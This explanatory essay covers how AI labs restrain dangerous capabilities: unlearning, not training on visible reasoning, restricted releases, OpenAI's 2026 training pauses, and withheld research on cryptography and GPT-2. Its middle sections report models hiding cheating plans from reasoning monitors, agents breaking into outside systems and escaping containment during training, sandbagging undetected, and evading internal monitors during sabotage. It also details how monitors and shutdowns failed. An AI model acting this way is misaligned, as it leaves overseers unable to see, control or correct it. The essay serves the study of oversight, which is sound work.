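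Cybersecurity was one of the four subjects, and removing it did not noticeably harm the rest of the model. But the experiment measured how well the model predicted text about cybersecurity, not whether it could break into a computer. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same work, says that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic has not used the method in Claude.

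A lab also gives up less with removable modules than with exclusion. It still builds and keeps the ability, so a thief or a careless employee could release the complete model. For hacking abilities, labs have mostly relied on restricting who can use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### Declining to train on visible reasoning

Labs can also decide not to use a training method. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers or automated monitors read it for signs of cheating or deception. Developers could easily penalize a model whenever its reasoning looks bad, but the model might then learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

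*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (OpenAI, March 2025) describes a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks and often revealed the plan in its written reasoning. When researchers penalized such reasoning, the model eventually learned to leave the plan out but kept cheating. The paper recommends that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning, even if that means accepting some misbehavior that training might have reduced.

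OpenAI had already committed to some restraint when it introduced its o1 model in September 2024, saying that it could not train the model's reasoning to follow company policy or please users if it wanted to use that reasoning for monitoring. In February 2025, Anthropic said that it had not applied its usual character training to the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both companies were describing their current practice and made no promise about later models.

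In July 2025, more than 40 researchers from organizations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called visible reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety. The paper asked developers to measure how informative this reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. This was a weaker request than a ban, perhaps partly because the boundary is hard to draw, since a lab that rewards only a model's final answers can still change how the model reasons.

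A lab gives up relatively little by not training directly on a model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning will be untidy or embarrassing, but the lab can hide it from customers or summarize it. Outsiders can rarely check whether a lab has avoided this training, because they cannot see what it rewards.

Restraint may not be enough to keep models' visible reasoning useful. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could deteriorate. By December, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

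A lab that never penalizes a model's reasoning avoids one cause of hidden reasoning, but it cannot make the model write down steps it no longer needs to write. Preserving visible reasoning might require labs to give up something more valuable, such as model designs that do more of their thinking internally, and no frontier company is known to have promised to do that.

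## Stopping training and restricting release: the cases of 2026

A model that programs well can usually hack too, so AI companies have had to control hacking mostly by means other than excluding it from the training data. They can limit who uses a finished model or delay the training that would make the next one more dangerous. In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to one model, and OpenAI restricted some functions of another and twice stopped training.

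### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected organizations access to the model through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first.

The plan depends on giving defenders a head start. A defender who finds a flaw has to wait for maintainers to write a fix and for users to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model can find 1,000 serious flaws and that maintainers and users can patch 50 a week. If attackers get a similar model after 9 weeks, 550 flaws are still unpatched, but if it takes them 20 weeks, none are. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls such a head start a "defender's window".

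In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at turning flaws into working attacks. On that trend, other leading models would have reached the same level around November. Epoch AI was less sure that the model had brought a practical gain in finding flaws.

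That finding supports restricting the model more than it supports Glasswing. Attackers benefit directly from a model that exploits known flaws, since many computers run unpatched software. Defenders mainly need to find and fix flaws, although a working attack helps them decide which to fix first.

On 9 June, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with much the same ability, for general use. Its safeguards sent requests they detected as dangerous to a weaker model that could do less harm, but customers still got Fable 5's help with any dangerous request the safeguards missed.

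By early August OpenAI suspected that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the highest level of hacking ability on OpenAI's scale, and it released Astra on 3 September. In April Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that Astra took over a much harder simulated company network in every completed run. The testers had switched off Astra's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access. Even so, OpenAI had very probably passed Mythos Preview within five months, about two months sooner than the trend implied.

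Open-weight models matter more to the defenders' head start, since nobody can screen their use. It is less clear whether or when they caught up with Mythos Preview. The best of them trail the leading commercial models by some months. Adding that gap to Mythos Preview's seven-month lead suggests that defenders might have had very roughly a year before attackers could download an equivalent.

### Astra and the summer pause

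OpenAI explained on 18 August how it had responded to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed this work case by case to decide what could safely resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

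On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

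An accident, the Hugging Face incident, rather than the threshold, seems to have caused the two-week halt in training, which was the broadest part of the summer pause. OpenAI described the halt in the past tense on 18 August, so it probably began by about 4 August, before the company had reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident specifically, but it wrote in its 1 September post that it had stopped training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. The threshold then seems to have led to narrower restrictions on Astra.

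| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access | After the July break-in | Case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Probably by 4 August | Two weeks later |
| Internal Astra work below the new security standard | 7 August | As each piece of work met the standard |
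| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Before 1 September | After 1 September |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that rating. In the same post, it declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release, so confirming the rating delayed nothing. The whole delay came while OpenAI was still unsure, which shows how much depends on what a company does with an unclear result. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening its controls, it would have had two days to tighten them before the release.

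OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first statement. The threshold probably delayed the release by less than 27 days, because the company would have spent some of that time testing Astra anyway. The release also did not depend on the large run that OpenAI held until 28 August, because that run was for future versions of Astra.

Astra's safeguards were much better than those on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model. In tests designed to trick the models into forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test based on the July break-in. It gave a model a very hard task and the chance to attack the systems around it instead of solving the problem. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the runs, and Astra in none.

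However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, concedes that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers instructed it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. This weakens the case for release, which relied partly on monitoring. OpenAI responds that these results mostly come from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. This is somewhat reassuring, but with less reliable monitors, OpenAI has to rely more on the model behaving well.

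OpenAI also held back part of what Astra could do. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and the company planned to admit more defenders later through a program called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got the ordinary model, with safeguards that OpenAI expected to interrupt some legitimate work. Compared with Glasswing, this restriction cost OpenAI less in sales, because most customers do not want a model for hacking.

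### The September pause and offline training

Seventeen days after Astra's release, another OpenAI research model got around the company's internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It announced the halt about five days later. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026).

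TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours, until somebody stopped it by hand. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff who received a top-priority alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert counted as top priority, the run continued for about two hours longer than the procedure allowed.

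Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI decided to stop training the model that had escaped and start a new run with better alignment training, which meant discarding work it had already paid for.

The most lasting result is that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. A model learning to do research still needs something to search, so OpenAI has to supply material inside a closed environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes this as building "an offline world". OpenAI had its strongest models attack the barriers around this environment. They found ways out of hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to isolate a program, as well as new paths to the internet and ways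 to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. It is better for OpenAI to discover these flaws in its own tests than through another escape, but barriers with that many flaws may well have others.

OpenAI has also changed how it stops a run. 日本時事新聞 reports that a job now ends automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and that a halt order cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of being issued. The automatic stop is probably the more important change, because most of the delay in September came before anyone gave a halt order.

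Customers want agents that can use the real internet, with its broken pages and changing information, and a model that practices offline on stored material may be less prepared for it. OpenAI has kept to the restriction for about two months. Unlike either pause, the restriction has no planned end, so OpenAI will have to keep to it under competitive pressure for longer.

### What has to stop, and what lets it restart

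In the summer, OpenAI decided which training jobs to pause based mostly on whether they met new security requirements. Astra training that met them continued, while a significant number of other jobs waited. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. In September it stopped everything involving its most capable models, whatever the purpose.

A narrow pause interrupts less work but requires the company to know where the danger is. OpenAI was wrong about this before July. It concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and models its staff were using, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every other run in which a model used tools. The break-in then came from a cybersecurity evaluation. After a surprise like that, a broad pause makes more sense until the company knows what went wrong. A broad pause also makes more sense if the fault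 is in a shared system, because a gap that one model finds in the internet filter may be open to every other model behind it.

A company that pauses training still has to continue some work, or it will never have evidence for restarting. While its largest run was on hold, OpenAI did smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. This is a sensible way to learn without taking the full risk, but it assumes that a bigger run will not produce abilities that the smaller ones did not reveal. OpenAI says that safety arguments for AI are less rigorous than those for aviation or nuclear power, partly because new complexity appears at each level of capability.

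The company published its safety-case guidelines on 28 September, in the middle of the September pause. They cover both starting and continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, sets out a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. The training team writes an argument that the run is safe. It has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, the team checks for faulty exercises that would reward cheating, and for signs that the model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them.
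2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the argument. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.
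5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company starts its plan for pausing every run that relies on it.

The veto gives the head of safety a power that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not have. As with the two vetoes at Northgate, three vetoes will block more of the dangerous runs but also more of the safe ones, and the reviewers will make many of the same mistakes because they read the same document. The dissent report is meant to reduce this problem by ensuring that they read at least one argument against the run. Two of the three reviewers also lead the research they are judging.

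The rule about alerts might not have stopped the September run, because it applies when nobody acknowledges an alert, and in September somebody did so within minutes. A better rule would take effect when nobody makes a decision, as in the 30-minute procedure from August, and would shut down the run without relying on a person. OpenAI now automatically stops a model that reaches the internet, but a model can do harm in other ways, such as damaging the company's own systems.

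OpenAI also wants its board's Safety and Security Committee to see the safety arguments, and auditors to have enough access to check them. Senior leaders' performance reviews would reflect how well they handled safety, which would give them some reason to take a pause seriously. The company was still introducing these practices when it published them. In both 2026 pauses, OpenAI itself decided that it had met the conditions for restarting. Outsiders could not measure whether it had met the September condition, which was that it be "confident" in its safeguards.

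OpenAI's monitoring continues to use computing power after the 11-day pause in training ends, for as long as the company keeps it running. The overhead is roughly 20% of inference, the computing a model does when it runs, though it varies a lot between types of work. The system checks the model's internal activity at every token, then passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that need more computing. OpenAI applies similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra whenever the model has tools, so the total overhead grows with the number of customers.

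### Real sacrifices or short delays

Three of the four questions in the test have fairly clear answers. The capabilities were in reach, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already built the models they restricted, and OpenAI's large run went ahead as soon as the company allowed it. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI resumed only after the protections it had asked for were in place, so both of its pauses held by the company's own standard. Other companies also supplied similar abilities, and anyone who could not get Astra in August could already buy Fable 5.

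Whether Anthropic kept to its decision depends on what the restriction was for. If Anthropic was waiting for safeguards that could catch the most dangerous requests, Fable 5 met that condition. If it was waiting for defenders to repair the software everyone relies on, two months was very short, because the time between a flaw's discovery and the last user's update is often longer than that.

The hardest question is what the companies gave up. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) is skeptical, noting that both companies were slowing or pausing some of their work, which they preferred to call "pacing", but neither was stopping. Both were also preparing to go public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and a company about to do that has good reason to look responsible after a break-in.

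Astra does not seem to have lost many customers by being released late. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September so many people were using Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A shortage of computing power also makes pausing training cheaper, if the company can use the idle chips to serve paying customers. OpenAI may have been able to do some of this in late September, though not every training cluster is suitable for serving customers.

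On the other hand, OpenAI slowed down even though it risked losing ground to its closest competitor, Anthropic, which was still training. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had cited its 186-page risk report to argue that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. That argument looks weaker now than it did in August because, as TechSpot notes, Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations.

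Warning people about a product does not obviously help to sell it, either. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down the talk of AI doom, although another investor found the warnings credible.

The September pause is the best evidence of sacrifice. It covered all of OpenAI's most capable models, came without warning, and ended with the company abandoning a partly trained model. The summer pause is weaker evidence, since much of the work continued and OpenAI released Astra within weeks. Glasswing falls between the two. Anthropic passed up about two months of general sales of its strongest model, but it gained favorable publicity and close relationships with some of the world's largest software companies.

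These delays all lasted weeks or months, and the companies went on to build and sell more capable models. Short delays can still be useful. Hugging Face would have been better off if OpenAI had built its offline environment before July, and OpenAI was able to resume training in one after 11 days. But nobody has yet seen a frontier company go a year without a capability it badly wanted, or continue a pause while a rival took its customers.

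### What the US government did

The companies made these decisions themselves, and no federal law required either to wait. OpenAI justified its restrictions on Astra by its own framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic cited Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

The government was involved in smaller ways. On 7 August OpenAI promised to work with government agencies to test Astra's abilities, which could have given officials an informal chance to object. In September the company also warned several federal agencies, as possible victims, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on their websites over the summer. For example, the agents had collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. The commission said the agents had not accessed any nonpublic information.

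President Trump opposed a slowdown. The week OpenAI announced its September pause, he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers. But he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China. A company that paused could therefore expect no help from the White House in making its competitors pause too.

After the August announcement, lawmakers stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Lehane (2026), writing on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. Altman had also discussed a voluntary joint pause with rival labs, Siddiqui reports, but companies that coordinate without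 a law authorizing it take a legal risk. Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot.

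## Withholding publication: what secrecy buys and for how long

A lab can resume a paused training run and pause it again if something goes wrong, but it can't recall a paper that thousands of people have downloaded. Because it can still publish a withheld paper later, it has good reason to wait when the danger is unclear. How much waiting achieves depends on how soon somebody else finds the same thing and on what defenders do in the meantime.

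### What a lab can hold back

A lab has several options, from least to most secretive:

1. Publish everything, but late. People who find flaws in software usually warn its maker first and tell the public some weeks later, when a fix is ready.
2. Publish the result and keep the method. The US biosecurity board first recommended this for the bird flu papers. Defenders learn that they have a problem, but competitors learn that the thing can be done, which may save them months of doubt.
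3. Publish the method and keep the trained model. Anyone who wants the model then has to pay to build it.
4. Share with a few, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Somebody has to choose the few and trust them.
5. Say nothing. Attackers get no hint, but defenders get no warning and nobody can check the lab's judgment.

A lab can reasonably decide how much to disclose by looking first at the remedy. If defenders need the details to fix the problem, some of them must have those details. If the remedy doesn't depend on the details, a warning is enough. If no remedy exists, telling anyone mostly helps attackers. When in doubt, a lab can start by disclosing little, since it can release more later but can't take back what it has already released.

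### Weighing help to attackers against help to defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) suggest deciding whether to publish research by asking if publication would do more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent the misuse.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would discover the knowledge themselves or hear it from one another anyway, and whether they could use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to have discovered it. How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

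Some would have researchers decide whether to publish by asking "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They would set aside the common replaceability argument, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. If five labs each publish because the other four will, all five publish, even if every one of them would have preferred that none did. The question makes sense as a rule for a field. But a lab that wants to know what withholding its own paper will achieve can't ignore a rival's forthcoming paper, unless it has some hope that the rival follows the rule too.

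Publishing a software flaw is usually better than keeping it secret. Attackers may well find it themselves, since software has a steady supply of flaws. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the problem completely, and many computers install it automatically. So researchers disclose the flaw after giving the maker time to prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in door locks that a researcher published in 2003. The paper showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, a change that can't be installed automatically like a software patch.

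An AI training method is often more like the locks. Suppose that Northgate, the invented lab, finds a way to train a small model to hack as well as one that costs twenty times as much. A large intelligence agency might discover the method itself, and a lone criminal couldn't use it. Publication would most help a gang with a few competent programmers and some rented chips, which could use the method but probably not discover it. Defenders would gain too, because they could search their own software for flaws more cheaply. But each flaw that attackers find with the method needs its own patch, and few of the organizations at risk have anyone who could train a model.

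Northgate should probably announce that cheap hacking models are coming and share the method with a few vetted security teams without publishing it. The answer could change if several competitors already had the method. The framework also leaves out all benefits unrelated to security, such as cheaper models for hospitals, so it can only be part of the decision.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI was the first well-known AI lab to openly withhold a model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing English. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments, so it chose a staged release, publishing weaker versions first and stronger ones later, after watching what happened.

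| Date in 2019 | Release | Parameters |
|---|---|---:|
| 14 February | OpenAI's smallest version | 124 million |
| May | OpenAI's second version | 355 million |
| 20 August | OpenAI's third version | 774 million |
| 22 August | An independent copy of the largest version | 1.5 billion |
| 5 November | OpenAI's largest version | 1.5 billion |

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had done master's degrees at Brown University, made the independent copy of OpenAI's large model to show that a malicious group could do the same. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. OpenAI had withheld the model, its training code and its data, but had described the method in a paper. Researchers at the University of Washington had also published code for Grover, a similar model built to study fake news. Gokaslan and Cohen kept the cost low by following the published method and adapting Grover's code.

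A close equivalent of GPT-2 was available to download 189 days after OpenAI announced the model, and OpenAI withheld its own full version for another 75 days. Its request for restraint had some effect, since Connor Leahy, a student who also tried to copy the model in the summer of 2019, decided not to release his version after talking to OpenAI. But OpenAI needed to persuade everyone who could copy the model, and it failed to persuade the two people who released the equivalent.

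When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it couldn't see every threat. It had shared the larger versions with outside researchers, who found that people rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest's. The delay may have prevented misuse, but more likely the model was not very dangerous, since no wave of GPT-2 propaganda is known to have followed once everyone had it.

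Critics said that OpenAI had overstated the danger to get attention. It had briefed journalists before the announcement, and headlines about a text generator too dangerous to release were useful to a lab that set up a profit-making arm the next month. But OpenAI had predicted in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would reduce what it published, so it didn't invent the idea for this release. It could have wanted both safety and attention. OpenAI called the release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and it needed publicity to test a new norm.

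The critics also changed their arguments. Shevlane and Dafoe note that Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team later published one in full, he said that they were dangerous and should be open for that reason, because defenders needed the tools. His new argument came from computer security, as did Gokaslan's complaint that software researchers often wait only about a month to disclose a flaw. A month is enough in software because the maker is writing a patch, but nobody was going to produce an equivalent fix for readers fooled by plausible text, in one month or in nine.

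On the four-question test, GPT-2 was clearly within OpenAI's reach, OpenAI gave up little by withholding it because it had no product to sell, and others supplied the capability first. It is harder to say whether the decision held, because OpenAI never set a measurable condition for releasing the largest model. It had promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months, which it did.

### Secrecy for commercial reasons

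Four years later OpenAI had a product and published much less. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave test results and described safety work but left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The company cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important.

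Google DeepMind has also restricted publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and now required more people to approve them. One researcher could not imagine the company today publishing the transformer, the model design behind nearly all current language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had stopped a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws.

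Outsiders can rarely tell whether a lab withheld a paper for safety or for commercial reasons. The six-month commercial embargo is about as long as the GPT-2 replication lag, and a six-month delay for safety would look the same. The evidence that would settle the question is usually in what the lab withheld. The two reasons also overlap, because a method that helps competitors also helps the careless ones. Anthropic's reason for removing evidence from METR's assessment was that publishing it could speed up other developers, which is both a safety concern and a commercial one.

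A lab's behavior offers some clues about whether it is withholding a result for safety or for business. A lab worried about misuse has reason to show the full result to people who don't compete with it, such as government testers, while a lab protecting a trade secret would rather show nobody. Making publication conditional on a defense being ready suggests a safety motive, and making it conditional on a product launch suggests a business one. If the lab withholds embarrassing results as readily as dangerous ones, its claims about danger deserve less credit. These clues don't prove a motive, because Northgate, with its cheap hacking model, could pass all of these checks and still be glad that its rivals don't have the method.

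### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The statement of 5 December 2026 about weaknesses in internet cryptography is the most important current case of AI labs withholding a discovery. It came at the end of a week that was confusing partly because Anthropic had just published a different cryptographic result.

That earlier result concerned lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist attack by future quantum computers. Anthropic showed it on 16 November to members of a new group of 21 cryptographers. GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) describes the group as advising researchers on how to disclose such advances. Anthropic published the result two weeks later, and on the same day the group released CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*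 (2026), which found that the attack was far less practical than older ones. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would need a large quantum computer, which nobody has, and far more than 2^1000 operations, a number with 302 digits.

Publishing that method gave attackers nothing they could use soon and let cryptographers start looking for improvements and alternatives. The framework would favor publication here, and two weeks of private review had little downside.

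The withheld discovery became public in stages. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The companies issued their own statement three days later.

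The companies told the US government, then consulted it on what to disclose and when. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then heard from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Some technology firms also got briefings. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that the head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, described receiving one. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, understands that the cryptographers who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

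Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Neither the companies nor the governments have named the affected algorithms or said whether the flaws merely weaken them or break them, as Johnson (2026) reported on 6 December in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

The British agency has given the clearest outside confirmation. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in use, and had nothing to do with the lattice paper. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. His statement is good evidence that the discovery is real, but weaker evidence of how serious it is, since the agency relied at least partly on what the Americans had passed on. The US standards body, NIST, has said publicly only that it remains confident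 in the post-quantum standards and will soon bring forward the date for retiring the old ones. The 21 cryptographers have assessed only the lattice paper.

#### A warning that gives clues

Within hours of the NSA's notice, outsiders were trying to work out what the agency was hiding. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), written by a cryptography engineer, went through the list of algorithms that the agency wanted operators to look for. The list covered elliptic curves, which underlie much of today's encryption, except for two large ones. It didn't single out RSA, the other main type. Valsorda concluded that the smaller curves, including P-256, which much of the web uses, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

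Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's older guidance had already approved the same large curve and the same long RSA keys. The list would look the same without a new attack, so it is hardly evidence of one. Valsorda's better clue was that the agency suddenly accepted a mixed scheme, combining old and new algorithms, that it had previously advised against. That suggests a hurry but doesn't show which algorithm caused it. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographer's sense of being weaker than it should be. If that is right, the secret of which algorithm to attack lasted about a day after the first public warning, though the method is still secret as far as anyone knows.

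The companies could warn people without revealing the details because the remedy doesn't depend on them. Whichever old algorithm is weak, the advice is to move to the post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. By contrast, defenders can do very little about a software flaw if they don't know which program is affected.

But the silence also causes problems. Operators with thousands of systems don't know which to replace first. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices plunged during the week while officials tried to reassure people that bank accounts were safe. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade that takes important systems offline. And replacing the encryption won't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded and can decrypt later.

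#### How long the silence can help

Two labs found these weaknesses separately and, it seems, within months of each other, so a third could probably find them too. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography. Schneier thinks this restriction will help for only a few months, until openly available models catch up.

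Defenders need longer than that. Anthropic and OpenAI will still be moving their own systems in 2027, though they plan to finish the critical ones first. Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030, and an American order from June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish completely. The position is better than those dates suggest, because Whitehouse says about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Still, if others need months to find the method, secrecy will protect the defenders who move quickly but not those who need years.

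Anthropic and OpenAI argue against stopping the research itself. They say finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Chen's instruction seems to conflict with this position, although OpenAI could ban casual attempts and keep a small, closed team that tests its models. Both companies are adding safeguards so that their models don't help anyone else develop such attacks.

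The labs have not said what would lead them to publish, so nobody will be able to tell whether they kept to their decision. Each lab could partly fix this with little effort by publishing a hash of its findings, a short digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents. It could later use the hash to prove what it had known and when.

### Fission, and what makes secrecy last

Physicists faced a similar choice after the discovery of nuclear fission at the end of 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible, and early in 1939 he asked his colleagues not to publish on it. The attempt failed within weeks because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris reported that fission releases extra neutrons, which a chain reaction needs, and the Americans then saw no point in holding back.

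In June 1940 two physicists in California published the discovery of element 93, a step toward plutonium, and the British complained that publishing it would help Germany. American scientists then set up a committee under Gregory Breit, and journals sent it papers on uranium. Most authors agreed to delay publication. The *Physical Review* received early papers on plutonium in 1941 and printed them in 1946.

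One withheld measurement may have done much to steer the German nuclear program away from graphite reactors. Enrico Fermi's group found that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and could therefore be used in a reactor, but Leo Szilard persuaded them not to publish this. A German team tested less pure graphite and got discouraging results, and the German program relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much secrecy contributed to this choice, since some German scientists understood the problem of impurities and the army may have found purer graphite too expensive.

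The silence also led a young Soviet physicist to infer that the Americans were building a bomb. Georgy Flerov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without any outside cause. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals for reactions to his work. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He wrote to Stalin in April with his conclusion. His letter was not the only reason the Soviet government restarted its uranium research that autumn, because Soviet spies had already obtained a British report on the bomb.

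Secrets last longer when few people hold them. If each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is 5% with ten people and 63% with 200. The Manhattan Project needed far more than 200 people, and Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed its work to Moscow. The number of people who know about the cryptographic weaknesses is not public, but they now include staff at two companies, officials in at least two countries and some of the firms that will have to fix them.

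Secrets also last longer when the route to the same result is slow. By 1974 researchers at IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and they kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics didn't publish the idea until around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the history in 1994. The secret lasted about sixteen years because only a handful of people outside government could find it, and each of them had to do the mathematics by hand. The Soviet Union, even with stolen plans, needed four years after the American bomb to test its own because it had to build reactors and factories. An AI lab's rivals can reach the same result without rare experts or a new industry if they have a good enough model and someone thinks to ask it the question.

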